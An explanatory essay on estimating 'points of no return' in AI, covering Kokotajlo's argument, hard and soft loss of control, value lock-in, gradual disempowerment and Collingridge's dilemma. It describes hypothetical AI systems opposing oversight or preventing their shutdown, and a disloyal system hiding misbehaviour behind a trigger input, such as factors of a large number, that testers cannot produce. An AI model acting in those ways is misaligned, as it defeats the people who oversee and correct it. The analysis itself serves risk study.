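# Estimating points of no return in AI development and deployment

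## What a point of no return is, and for whom

A point of no return is the last moment at which a given person or group still has a reasonable chance of preventing or undoing an outcome with the means they have. The phrase comes from air navigation, where it marked the place on a long flight beyond which the aircraft no longer had enough fuel to return to the airfield it had left. Pilots of large aircraft calculate a similar limit for the runway before each flight. Above a certain speed, they take off even if an engine fails, because there may not be enough runway left to stop.

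In discussions of AI, "point of no return" refers loosely to a wide range of events. It can mean the day an AI system takes power from people, the day a company publishes a model's weights online, or the year a hospital finds that it cannot operate without the AI software it rents.

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind train them using a program that repeatedly adjusts a very large set of numbers, called weights, until the model does well at predicting text, writing software or whatever else the training rewards. For practical purposes, the weights are the model. Anyone who has a copy of them can run the model, and can also train it further to change how it behaves.

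Deployment means putting an AI system into use, inside the company that built it or among customers. If the weights stay on the company's own computers, the company can withdraw the model fairly quickly. How much this matters depends on where the model was working. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) uses "deployment context" to mean the intended use together with the environment the system runs in. A model that helps students with essays and the same model inside a power grid are two different deployments.

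The developer of an open-weight model releases its capabilities by publishing the weights for anyone to download. The developer cannot recall copies that other people have downloaded. If it later changes its mind, it can withhold only the weights of future models.

Dependence tends to build up without anyone deciding on it. A bank lets a model handle complaints, the complaints staff leave, and the bank writes its next set of procedures on the assumption that the model will be there. This process, by which a technology in use becomes expensive or disruptive to replace, is called entrenchment. Two quantities describe how far it has gone: the reversal cost, which is the money and disruption it would take to undo the decision to adopt the technology, and the reversal time, which is how many months or years that would take.

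### The date that matters

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo applied the idea to AI in a much-linked blog post, *The date of AI Takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020). The post starts from career advice. If AI is going to take over the world in ten years, a plan that needs twelve years to work is a bad plan, so people who worry about AI spend a lot of time guessing when a takeover will happen. Kokotajlo argued that they should plan around the day "we AI risk reducers lose the ability to significantly reduce AI risk", because an AI takeover in the obvious sense, with machines firmly in political control, could come years after the last chance to prevent it. That day might also come before any of the milestones that forecasters watch, such as the world economy doubling in four years or the deployment of superhuman AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that can do more or less any intellectual work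 a person can).

Kokotajlo sketched three ways this could happen. In one, a superhuman AGI is still in its "box", cut off from the outside world. Nobody knows how to align it (make it reliably pursue what its makers want). Other developers will soon have their own version and switch it on, and there is no time to convince them of the danger. The AIs might take years to gain control, but the people who saw this coming can no longer prevent it.

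In another, no single AI is very impressive. Many weak and narrow systems have worked their way into the economy. They improve much faster than the methods for keeping them safe, and they make so much money that slowing them down is politically hopeless. The remaining story has AI that is good at little except persuasion, and persuasion tools have left public debate so tribal that no government or AI project will take a warning seriously. (Or perhaps, Kokotajlo added, the people who give the warnings have fallen apart as a community themselves.)

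In all of these stories, someone could still physically shut the AI down, but they no longer have time to persuade rivals, or they have lost political support, or their society can no longer think clearly. A different actor might not have the same problem. In the story of the boxed AGI, a government able to close every competing laboratory by force could still act, and that possibility turned out to be the post's weak point.

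For support, Kokotajlo quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, who had made much the same point about risks to humanity's survival. Ord advised people to "focus on the time of action", when they can still do something, and to pay less attention to the time of the event itself. Ord mentioned climate change, where the effects arrive so late that the world could pass the point of no return well before it feels them. In one short paragraph near the end of the post, Kokotajlo also allowed that influence might be lost gradually over several years rather than on a single day, and that the loss might have started already.

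### A ball and a net

On LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion takes place, users review old posts each year. One reviewer of *The date of AI Takeover* accepted its main point, that the time to prevent something is before it happens, but disliked almost everything about how the post put it. The reviewer argued that a point of no return is a feature of somebody's plan, not of the world, and exists only relative to a class of interventions.

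The argument uses the example of a falling ball. When it becomes too late to stop the ball from hitting the ground depends on what is available to stop it. The reviewer suggested a net of unknown strength. Suppose the ball weighs 1 kg and the net tears if the ball's momentum (mass times speed) exceeds 20 kg·m/s. Gravity adds 9.8 metres per second to the ball's speed every second, so its momentum after *t* seconds is 9.8 × *t*. The net can therefore stop the ball until 20/9.8, or about 2.0, seconds after it is dropped. For the same fall, a net twice as strong can stop it until 40/9.8, or about 4.1, seconds.

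Suppose the ball in the reviewer's example falls from 50 metres. It lands after about 3.2 seconds with a momentum of about 31 kg·m/s. The stronger net can withstand that, so the person holding it has until impact to catch the ball. The person holding the weaker net has to catch it more than a second before impact, before its momentum grows too large. If each net takes a second to unroll, both people have to start a second sooner.

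A forecaster who puts the point of no return at 2031 has already assumed something about what people will be able to do by then. Using that date to work out how much people need to do is circular, because the date depends on that assumption.

The reviewer also objected to the word "date". An AI takeover would be a physical event, and a historian could record when it happened. But influence over the future depends on so many causes that the reviewer expected a long decline with no identifiable point of no return. On this view, anyone pessimistic about AI should say that most of the loss has already happened. Some of it happened when OpenAI launched, some in 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener did not drop everything to work on the problem, and arguably some when the ancient Greeks failed to discover natural selection.

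Kokotajlo agreed with nearly all of this, but it did not much change his view. He pointed out that the post refers to a "we", so the point of no return was relative to a group from the start, and he thought most readers knew that. On the Greeks, he had meant influence relative to what the group has *now*. Earlier losses don't count, and the point of no return comes when the group loses most of the little influence it has left. He offered to label the post a toy model if it went further in the review. The reviewer replied that an author who understood the problem well would have addressed the criticism in the text. Another commenter thought the post's first sentence had done so.

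The reviewer's logic seems right, but a date can still be meaningful when the decline is slow, though it depends on where one draws the line. Suppose a government's chance of reversing some AI decision falls steadily from 80% to 20% over ten years, or six percentage points a year. It drops below 60% after 3.3 years and below 40% after 6.7. Two people who agree on all the facts could therefore place the point of no return more than three years apart, if one draws the line at 60% and the other at 40%. If the same fall takes a week because a company has published a model's weights, the choice of line hardly matters and giving a date does no harm.

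### A definition with three blanks

The exchange suggests a definition that makes its user fill in the missing parts. For an actor A, a set of means M and a probability p:

*The point of no return is the latest time at which A can begin some action in M that still averts or undoes the outcome with probability at least p.*

The outcome has to be one that will happen without intervention, because if it was never likely, doing nothing would pass the test. The date can only stay the same or move later with more means, and stay the same or move earlier if a higher probability of success is required.

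The word "latest" matters because chances can rise as well as fall, for example when people learn more about the systems they are dealing with or when governments change. A year in which nothing would have worked is not a point of no return if something would work the next year.

Some actors have no such date because they never reached p. If p is 50%, for example, a campaign group that starts with a 3% chance of stopping a project is already below it. Kokotajlo's version gives that group a date, when its chance shrinks from 3% to almost nothing, and that date may well be more useful to someone choosing a career. For companies and governments, which start with real power, a fixed p is easier to work with.

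Climate scientists have calculated a point of no return. *The point of no return for climate action* (Aengenheyster, Feng and colleagues, 2018) estimates the last year in which policymakers could start to act and still have a 67% chance of keeping warming in 2100 below 2°C. Under one policy scenario for the growth of renewable energy, that year was 2035. The estimate specifies who would act, what policy they would follow and what chance of success they would have. It relies on a probabilistic model of carbon dioxide and temperature, derived from a large set of climate simulations, which gave a budget of 424 billion tonnes of carbon from 2015 onwards. There is no comparable model for AI, so the probabilities in arguments about it are mostly somebody's judgement.

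The point of no return for a single AI system can differ between actors and depends on the means they have. Suppose a company discovers a dangerous flaw in a model that it rents out to hospitals. The weights are on its own servers, so it can withdraw the model the same day. One of the hospitals let its scheduling staff go two years ago. It can stop using the model too, but it would need months to do the work any other way. If its patients cannot wait that long, the hospital has passed its own point of no return, even though the model can still be switched off. If the company had published the weights, it could no longer recall the model. A government with the power to inspect data centres could perhaps keep the model out of the large ones, but it could hardly keep it off every private computer.

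Writers on AI have different actors in mind when they describe a point of no return, often without saying so. *My AI Opinions*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, places it where, if an AI wanted to eliminate humanity, humans "would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping it". That includes an AI strong enough to eliminate humanity at once, and one that controls so much of government and the economy that people can no longer coordinate to change course. The actor in this definition is all of humanity, whereas Kokotajlo's definition concerns a fairly small group of worried people. Humanity can do everything the group can and a good deal more, so the group would normally run out of options first. For example, a parliament might still be able to pass a law that the group had given up hope of getting.

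It is not obvious what belongs in M. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. It holds that control always belongs to a particular actor at a particular level, so one group can have lost control of a situation that another group still controls. An actor in control needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, and enough capacity to deal with obstacles. By that standard, a regulator that has the legal power to order a shutdown but no way of noticing when one is necessary does not really have shutdown among its means.

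### When nobody will press the switch

In late 2025 an essayist on LessWrong distinguished two kinds of point of no return. A *hard* one comes when AI systems are powerful and intelligent enough to prevent humanity from turning them off. A *soft* one comes when people will not want to turn them off, for instance because the systems are too intertwined with the economy, the military, relations between states or people's love lives. The essayist thought the soft point was underrated, quite likely to come first, and roughly as difficult to recover from. In terms of the definition above, nothing in M works after the hard point, whereas after the soft point M still includes the off switch but A does not use it.

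*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) uses a similar distinction, taken from the International AI Safety Report, between active and passive loss of control. In *active* loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that get round or oppose human oversight. In *passive* loss of control, people hand over important decisions because of competitive pressure or trust in the systems, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee in practice. The match with hard and soft is imperfect, since people who cannot follow what a system is doing are in a different position from people who can follow it and like the results. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) describes a future that combines these two positions. Each gain in efficiency deepens dependence on AI, keeping pace with AI takes more AI, and eventually nobody can disentangle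 essential infrastructure and markets from it without risking collapse. This happens through a series of "small, apparently sensible decisions" rather than a coup.

One commenter on the essay thought the soft point had clearly passed already. Another cited GPT-4o, which OpenAI discontinued when GPT-5 came out and then revived for paying users because customers complained. This is weak evidence for a point of no return, since OpenAI did switch the model off and a newer one was available for the same work.

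The longer version of the essay puts the soft point at the moment when there is "not enough geopolitical will left" to turn AI off. A commenter raised the more serious objection that political will fluctuates. It may be absent today, appear in a few years and disappear again, so it seems odd to call its absence a point of no return. The commenter suggested that the leader of a large state could decide to stop superintelligent AI and bring the country into line behind the policy. Mass unemployment could also bring an anti-AI party to power, although the four years between elections might be far too long. The commenter admitted that neither was sure to work, even if somebody tried it.

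The essayist blamed the wording. The intended meaning was a state in which everything is so captive that no independent will to govern remains, which is a far stronger condition than nobody wanting to regulate AI right now. This reply saves the concept but makes the condition harder to test. Pollsters can find out whether anybody wants to regulate AI this year, but the stronger condition requires predicting whether anybody will ever again be in a position to want it. That prediction is close to a claim of lock-in, meaning an event after which a long-run feature of society is much less uncertain than before.

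On a less drastic reading of a soft point, the will to act may well return, but possibly too late. If it returns in 2040 and the systems became impossible to switch off in 2038, the last real chance was when people last had both the will and the ability to switch them off, perhaps many years earlier. On this reading, a lull in political will is more dangerous the closer the hard point is, and someone who thinks the hard point is far away, or will never come, has much less reason to worry about the lull.

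### Neighbouring ideas

A point of no return need not be bad. Passengers on a non-stop train pass one when the doors close, and most of them are glad to be on board. *My AI Opinions* gives a 20% chance, at the present level of effort on safety, that the first AIs past the point will want humanity gone. If humanity survives them, it gives a further 30% chance that humanity's potential will be permanently damaged in some other way. That leaves a 56% chance that passing the point turns out tolerably well.

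Stix and colleagues put the severity of a loss of control and its persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt, on separate axes. They also found that official definitions disagree about persistence. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which they might later regain. The International AI Safety Report requires that there be "no clear path to regaining control". Of the two, only the report's definition comes close to a point of no return. Stix and colleagues' scheme has no obvious place for a change that is permanent but fairly mild, because its gravest category combines permanence with the greatest severity, and they left out human disempowerment as too uncertain.

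A tipping point is easy to confuse with a point of no return. It is a value of some slowly changing condition at which a system moves to a different stable state. Someone leaning back on the hind legs of a chair reaches one at the angle where the chair starts to fall by itself. That angle is not a point of no return if someone standing behind can still catch the chair. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) makes a similar distinction for the climate. The "tipping level" is the amount of forcing (the push that greenhouse gases and other influences give to the climate) that brings about a particular consequence if it lasts long enough. The point of no return is a state of the climate beyond which the consequence follows even if people reduce the forcing. Oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, so forcing can exceed the tipping level for a while before the climate reaches the point of no return. The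 paper calls the tipping level the easier of the two to assess.

Hysteresis means that returning a condition to its old value does not restore the old state; the condition has to go back further. A light switch, for example, flips when pushed past the middle, but easing it back to that point does not flip it back. It needs a push beyond that. Ross and Woodward, two philosophers of science, call a causal relation irreversible when restoring the cause does not restore the effect. They note that this includes both effects that can never be undone, such as the burning of a letter, and effects that can be undone by other means. Putting a fallen bookshelf back up will not heal the bone it broke, but the bone can heal in other ways. Hysteresis is of this second kind, where the chance of repair can depend partly on the help available, such as a doctor for the broken bone.

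A high reversal cost does not by itself make a decision a point of no return. A couple can still call off their wedding a week beforehand, though they will lose the deposits and offend some relatives. A costly decision becomes a point of no return only when reversing it costs more than the actor can pay or takes longer than the actor can hold out. A national government could probably afford to rebuild a payments system that had come to depend on one AI supplier, but a small clinic in the same position might have to close within a month.

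## Lock-in and the gradual loss of human influence

Some writers on AI worry about decisions whose effects could last as long as civilisation. No human institution has come close to lasting that long, because rulers die, their heirs have different aims and their neighbours invade. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AGI would make such permanence possible. It claims that with AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, people could build an institution that pursued almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions.

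The institution might enforce a religion or a ban on weapons of mass destruction, or guarantee that people keep making decisions by vote. The essay claims that all of these institutions are feasible, but says much less about how likely anyone is to build one.

### Three premises

Such an institution would have to store its values without error, keep the AI systems that run it loyal to those values, and stop anyone or anything from overthrowing it.

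Storing an institution's founding values is the easy part of locking them in. Writing preserves too little, since nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a new technology. Finnveden and colleagues propose storing whole minds instead. These could be digital copies of human brains, or AI systems that have spent a long time learning exactly what the founders meant, and the institution could consult them whenever a new case came up. Digital records also allow error correction. If each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of going wrong in a century, the chance of losing the digit is about 0.03% with three copies and majority vote, and about 0.001% with five. This works only if the copies fail independently. A meteorite that hits a computer destroys every copy on it, so the institution would have to keep its copies far apart and replace damaged ones.

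Keeping AI systems loyal is harder, and the paper is less sure it can be done. Nobody yet knows how to align advanced AI, but the paper argues that a dominant institution would face an easier version of this problem than AI companies do. Human-level systems would be good enough for it. It could ban rival AI, so its own systems could be slow and expensive, and it could spend years studying each one. It could also accept values that were slightly off, because the alternative is to hand power to one generation of humans after another. The paper concludes that people could probably solve this easier problem given enough time, but acknowledges that they may not have it. If companies deploy AGI widely before anyone has solved the problem, the paper expects misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world, so failure would not restore the ordinary course of history, in which nothing lasts.

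An AI system that starts out loyal might not stay loyal. It has to learn about the world, and learning could change its values if they are intertwined with its other knowledge, as human values seem to be. Error correction would not prevent this, because it protects data from damage, not from changes a program makes while working properly. An institution relying on the system could respond by resetting it often and having less experienced copies supervise more experienced ones. For a difficult decision, it could start many fresh copies of the original, brief them differently and have them debate it.

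Copies of one system may share a blind spot, though, in which case a vote among them would not correct for it. The institution could test them in simulations, but a disloyal system might misbehave only when it receives an input the testers cannot produce, such as the two prime factors of an enormous number, which are very hard to find but easy to check. Suggested safeguards are to supervise a system closely whenever such an input appears and to use tools that read its internal computations.

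As a last resort, the institution could stop its systems from thinking about anything that unsettles them, halting philosophy and, if necessary, technology. The authors are especially confident about stability for millions of years on Earth because it is compatible with complete stagnation. They concede that open-minded institutions might all reach similar values through reasoning, in which case only institutions that refused to inquire could preserve a wide variety of values. They know of no credible objection to the possibility of total stability, but they also have no argument that rules out every source of drift.

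To show that an institution could prevent disruption, they assume it already dominates the world militarily and economically. Natural disasters would be a minor threat. Ord has put the risk that they permanently destroy civilisation at about 1 in 10,000 per century, which would give an institution a 37% chance of lasting a million years. AI systems should do better, since they do not catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if volcanic dust blocked out the sun.

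A regime using AGI to lock in its power would need to watch for rebels. "AGI and Lock-in" considers assigning one human-level AI to watch each person. In 2022, hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour to rent, or $88,000 a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 per decade, so ten years later the same surveillance might cost between $300 and $15,000 per person a year. A society made rich by AGI could afford that, and the paper suggests that much less surveillance would probably be enough.

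Foreign rivals are a more serious obstacle to lock-in. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years because other states defeated it. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that this may be the most important century in history, counted lock-in among the weakest points of that argument. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, he explained that technology could end ageing, generational change and shortages, but governments with perfect control at home could still attack each other. These attacks might stop if the first country to automate research gained the equivalent of a lead of several centuries, if the great powers divided up space by treaty, or if settlements in space were easier to defend than to attack. If the attacks continued, the result might still be predictable, because competition could fill the galaxy with whichever beings worked hardest and fought most aggressively.

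Finnveden and colleagues reply that a world government has been technically possible for only a short time, so its absence so far is weak evidence about the future. Their argument requires only that most of the world's powers could set one up if they agreed to. This answers the objection, but mainly because the claim is so modest. Predicting whether lock-in will happen still requires asking whether those powers would agree, and Finnveden and colleagues consider agreement a bigger obstacle than cost.

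They do offer one general reason to expect that some features of society will eventually settle. If society has a fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one given enough time. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 63% after a thousand years. Karnofsky similarly argued that governments that reject lock-in can always change their minds later, whereas a few years under one that favours it could be enough to bring lock-in about. The argument fails if the yearly chance keeps shrinking towards zero, but a society that achieved that would already have made something about itself very stable.

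### Lock-in as a fall in uncertainty

The essay defines lock-in as a sharp fall in uncertainty about some important feature of the long-run future, leaving far fewer possibilities with more than a trivial probability. The uncertainty is that of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of civilisations like ours. This observer knows much more than we do but still cannot predict things like the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born.

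Information theory measures uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in one toss of a fair coin. To calculate it for several outcomes, one multiplies each outcome's probability *p* by log₂(1/*p*) and adds up the results. Suppose the world could end up with any of four forms of government, each with a 25% chance. Each contributes 0.25 × 2, so the total is 2 bits. If an event then raises one form's chance to 97% and lowers the other three to 1% each, the total falls to 0.97 × 0.044 + 3 × 0.01 × 6.64, or about 0.24 bits, and the event counts as a lock-in under the essay's definition.

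The 0.24 is the same whether the form of government with the 97% is a dictatorship or a democracy that has made itself safe from coups. People who wanted the democracy would regard the event as a success, and few of them would want to undo it. A point of no return, by contrast, concerns an outcome that somebody might want to prevent or undo, so the same event could be a point of no return for generals who had hoped to stage a coup.

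An actor can also pass a point of no return without any lock-in. If a small campaign group loses its last influence over AI policy while three governments are still fighting over that policy, the group has passed its point of no return, but the outcome is as undecided as before.

In a 2020 book on threats to humanity, Ord defined lock-in as key aspects of a civilisation's future becoming almost impossible to change, which is closer to a point of no return. Finnveden and colleagues rejected this definition because it requires deciding who has which options. That is awkward when some of those involved are AIs designed not to want a change, because it is unclear whether they are unable to make it or only unwilling. Their own definition avoids this problem, but they admit that it does not distinguish a society that rashly fixed its first guess about how to live from one that thought for centuries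 and could still change its mind but is unlikely to.

### Lock-in escape velocity

*Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill, is a reply to the many people who care about the distant future but doubt that anyone alive today can predictably affect it, except by preventing human extinction. They argue that the effects of everything else will fade over time.

MacAskill first argues that extinction is less of a special case than it seems. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks another species would more likely than not eventually build a civilisation. He also puts the chance that aliens would otherwise settle our part of the universe at around 50%. If both chances are 50% and independent, the region has only a 25% chance of staying empty. Preventing extinction would then mostly affect who lives there. Anyone who thinks this effect matters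 already accepts that events this century can change what a distant civilisation is like, as well as whether one exists.

The other part of the reply concerns history, in which almost nothing has lasted. MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, which is unpredictable while it spins, although the ball always ends up in one slot. People have so far been unable to control the future because they die and cannot choose their successors' values. Technology could change that through AI-run institutions, unlimited lifespans, and the power to design new beings or make one's own beliefs permanent. For example, a religious zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt. Disruptions to rulers' plans could also become rarer if there were no more major inventions to make, if one group dominated the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that borders stopped moving.

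MacAskill estimates that the variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than extinction or AI takeover. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. If the future will be either excellent or worthless, moving from even odds to roughly 79% for one outcome and 21% for the other cuts the variance by a third. That is a large change for one century, though it still leaves much undecided. The estimate is one philosopher's judgement, and someone convinced by the washing-out argument could reasonably choose a much smaller number.

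The essay's most useful idea for estimating points of no return is *lock-in escape velocity*. Suppose the leaders of a new world government can make it very likely that they stay in power for 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure another 40. They never need the means to rule forever, as long as they keep extending their rule faster than it runs out.

If a regime's chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later period, about 81% of such regimes last for ever (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × … ≈ 0.81). If the chance stays at 10%, about 35% of regimes survive ten periods, 0.5% survive fifty, and none last for ever.

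The risk has to fall quickly as well as steadily. If the chance of losing power in successive periods is 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, reaching 0.1% in the hundredth, slightly under half of the regimes are left after a thousand periods, and all of them eventually lose power. Since MacAskill's periods double in length, a risk that halves each period means a yearly risk that drops to about a quarter each time. Past rulers did not achieve this, though MacAskill lists several who tried, from Pope Innocent III, whose crusade against the Cathars killed about 200,000 people, to Stalin and Pol Pot. The list shows that people with power often want to keep it, but his claim that they will succeed has to rest on the new technologies.

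In the case where the risk halves, people who want the government gone start with about a 19% chance of ever removing it. If it survives the first 10 years, their chance drops to about 10%, and after 30 years it is about 5%. Opponents who need at least a 10% chance therefore reach their point of no return at about the end of the first decade. By then the government has secured only the next 20 years, and the technology for ruling permanently may not exist. MacAskill concludes that the point of no return might come "well before there exist mechanisms for predictable path-dependence".

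He thinks it may already be possible to reach escape velocity, and suggests that America's founders could turn out to have done so. Their constitution has kept some of their values alive for about 250 years. If the United States wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI-run institutions on those values, the values could last for a very long time. Even then, 1787 would not have been a point of no return, because civil war, invasion or another country's lead in AI could still have changed the outcome.

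### Losing influence by degrees

MacAskill's world government wants to stay in power, but *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) describes how humans could lose influence without anyone intending it. In its scenario, companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, and later replace the people who make business decisions. The state comes to rely mostly on taxes from AI profits instead of taxes from its citizens' work, so it has less reason to give those citizens a say. AI systems also produce more and more of the culture people consume, which makes it harder for people to organise.

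A government might try to protect human jobs by law, but companies that profit from replacing people have a reason to lobby against such laws and influence public opinion, and their growing profits give them the means. Companies that hold back lose out to competitors. Kulveit and colleagues propose some ways to slow the process, but say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

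Giving power to AI does not always take it away from people. A shop owner who hires a good manager gives the manager power and may get more of what the owner wants. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, points out that most of the debate has tried to show that AI could gain vast power, and has neglected the further step from there to the disempowerment of humans. Kulveit and colleagues' story about taxes is an attempt to supply that step. Citizens lose influence because the state no longer needs their work, whether or not any AI wants power. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much of people's political influence really comes from their work. Pensioners do not work, and in many countries politicians are careful not to annoy them. (They do have votes, of course, and working relatives.)

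Chin and colleagues describe the same process at different scales. Humanity loses control as companies, offices and families each hand over decisions to AI, often for good reasons, and the effects compound. There is no central point of control to lose, because humanity has no single government or agreed goals.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024), the philosopher Kasirzadeh contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a superintelligent AI seizing control, with an "accumulative" one, in which many smaller harms weaken society until some event causes it to collapse permanently. In her example of the accumulative type, set in 2040, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025. Fake videos and propaganda have ruined public debate, household devices are easy to hack, and governments watch everyone. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across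 three continents. Markets crash, people riot, and governments that no longer trust each other fail to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity or permanently ruining its prospects. She replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites COVID-19, which began in one region and soon disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic shows how a collapse could spread, but it is a poor example of a lasting one because economies and supply chains largely recovered. For the catastrophe to be permanent, something would also have to stop people from rebuilding, and the 2040 scenario is vague about what that would be.

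If Kasirzadeh is right that a weakened society could be destroyed for good, however, the point of no return could come before the blackout. For example, a country might be so fragile that the next major blackout would destroy it permanently, with a 10% chance of one each year. If it needs five years to repair its institutions, it has a 59% chance of finishing before a blackout. If it needs ten, the chance is 35%. If the point of no return is where the chance of recovery falls below 50%, the country that needs ten years has passed it before any blackout has happened.

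### What would make it irreversible?

Jedlička's *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) criticises both gradual scenarios for leaving out resistance. They rely on positive feedback, in which each loss makes the next one easier, without allowing for negative feedback that might stop the process. People have often fought back. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. AI has already prompted strikes, hunger strikes and attempts to sabotage training data. The European Union, China and the United States also differ in their laws and institutions, so Jedlička expects AI to spread at different speeds and in different directions, with some paths possibly reversing.

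These examples show that people resist, but they are weaker evidence that resistance works. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. A strike works because the employer needs the strikers. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, AI gradually removes that need, and they also expect an AI-assisted security force to be able to contain a revolution. Jedlička's case is therefore strongest early on, while workers and voters still have leverage, and it depends on whether they act before losing too much of it.

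The loss of human influence could become irreversible if people lose the means of resistance one by one, until those that remain are too weak to recover the others. A failed uprising could also make it irreversible. Jedlička notes that suppressing a revolt may strengthen the existing order for decades or fix a society's path permanently. Historians could at least date that kind of turning point. Despite the criticism of gradual scenarios, Jedlička accepts that humanity could permanently lose control of AI.

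If people in one part of the world lose their influence over AI while people elsewhere keep theirs, those who keep it may be able to help the others, or at least provide an example of how to live differently. Finnveden and colleagues mention an argument that Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier. Humanity as a whole would pass the point of no return on this route only when the last society able to reverse the process lost that ability. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that competition puts pressure on exactly those societies, and it is hard to predict how long one could hold out.

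Jedlička argues that the date is harder to estimate because people react to what they expect. If enough of them believe that a loss of control is close, they may force governments to restrict AI, which could prevent the loss of control or delay it by decades. Jedlička calls a reaction strong enough to redirect AI development a "social singularity" and thinks it could happen before the technology reaches any dramatic threshold. A forecast of a point of no return could therefore turn out wrong because people took it seriously, or it could help bring that point about if people decided that nothing could be done.

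### Whether there is a moment of crossing

Ord held that a true existential catastrophe must be "the decisive moment of human history". Gradual disempowerment fits this description poorly, and even a deliberate lock-in might not have such a moment. Finnveden and colleagues imagine a society that makes itself a little more stable each decade while it decides what it values. Over hundreds of years, its values become very unlikely to change, without a sharp transition.

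A gradual process can still have a sharp threshold. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people and AI systems learn from each other's beliefs. Let *N* be the number of agents, and let λ₁ and λ₂ measure how much the humans trust the AI and the AI trusts the humans. The threshold is

(*N* − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ = 1.

With 101 agents, for example, the group reaches the threshold when both levels of trust are 0.1. With 10,001 agents, 0.01 is enough. The researchers ran 15 simulations at each of three settings. When the left-hand side of the inequality was 0.9, just below the threshold, the group's beliefs converged on the truth. At the threshold of 1.0, they still moved towards the truth but became overconfident. At 1.1, the group settled on a false belief in every run. Mutual deference causes these errors because each side can mistake its own opinion, repeated by the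 other, for new evidence.

In this model, a slight increase in trust can stop a society from correcting its mistakes. But the threshold is a tipping point, not necessarily a point of no return. Someone who noticed the problem soon after society crossed the threshold could presumably still persuade people to trust the AI less, before the false belief became entrenched. It is also far from clear how to measure λ for a real country, where people trust a chatbot about recipes but not about politics.

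*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" for human skills and institutions. Beyond it, rebuilding what people have lost would cost so much more than continuing to use AI that no institution would rationally do it. The threshold depends on how fast AI improves, how much institutions have delegated, and how widely the losses have spread. A ministry that keeps the same staff may therefore be closer to the threshold this year than last, because better AI makes rebuilding less worthwhile. The paper leaves open the threshold's value for any large system, and Kasirzadeh likewise leaves the critical thresholds of accumulating risk for later work.

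Permanent disempowerment requires both that people have little or no influence and that they have no realistic means of getting it back. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes influence on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that people have no meaningful say. A score near 0 describes only the situation at the time of the assessment, not whether it can be reversed. For example, an occupied country may have almost no say in its own affairs and still regain its independence a few years later with help from its allies.

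When human influence declines gradually, an actor can lose its last reasonable chance of reversing the process without any noticeable event, and different actors can lose that chance decades apart. A single company may soon be unable to return to human staff without losing customers to competitors. All the companies in a country could still return together if a law required it, and if foreign competition made that impossible for one country, several might manage it by treaty. Laws take longer to arrange than company decisions, and treaties take longer still, so people who wait until their own options are gone may not have time for the larger ones.

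Official procedures can make the loss of human influence harder to see. *Policy myopia* warns that public registers where people contest AI decisions might speed up that loss, because institutions that appear to listen gain the legitimacy to delegate even more. The paper calls this "legitimacy laundering". For example, a ministry could receive more complaints each year and answer them all, yet change fewer decisions in response until it changed none.

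## How earlier technologies became hard to reverse

In 1908 it would have been fairly easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have predicted what cars would do to the air in large cities. Today the damage is easy to measure, and countries have arranged their roads, jobs and houses around driving. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, used this example in a 1980 book, *The Social Control of Technology*, to illustrate what he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can control it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, Collingridge wrote, "control has become costly and slow".

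More research does not fully solve this problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that young technologies keep changing, and that their effects become evident only after companies have produced them on a large scale and people have built them into their lives and businesses. Evidence of harm therefore comes partly from the same widespread adoption that makes the technology hard to remove.

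### Decisions that are easy to correct

Collingridge thought attempts at better prediction would fail, so he advised people to make decisions they could easily correct. He called a decision "corrigible" if people can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, and if the mistake does little damage, which they can soon repair. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018) describes related advice for developers, such as keeping more than one technical option open and choosing systems whose performance suffers little from mistakes. The advice also includes preferring options with low fixed costs when nobody knows what a remedy would cost, because developers lose less if they have to abandon them.

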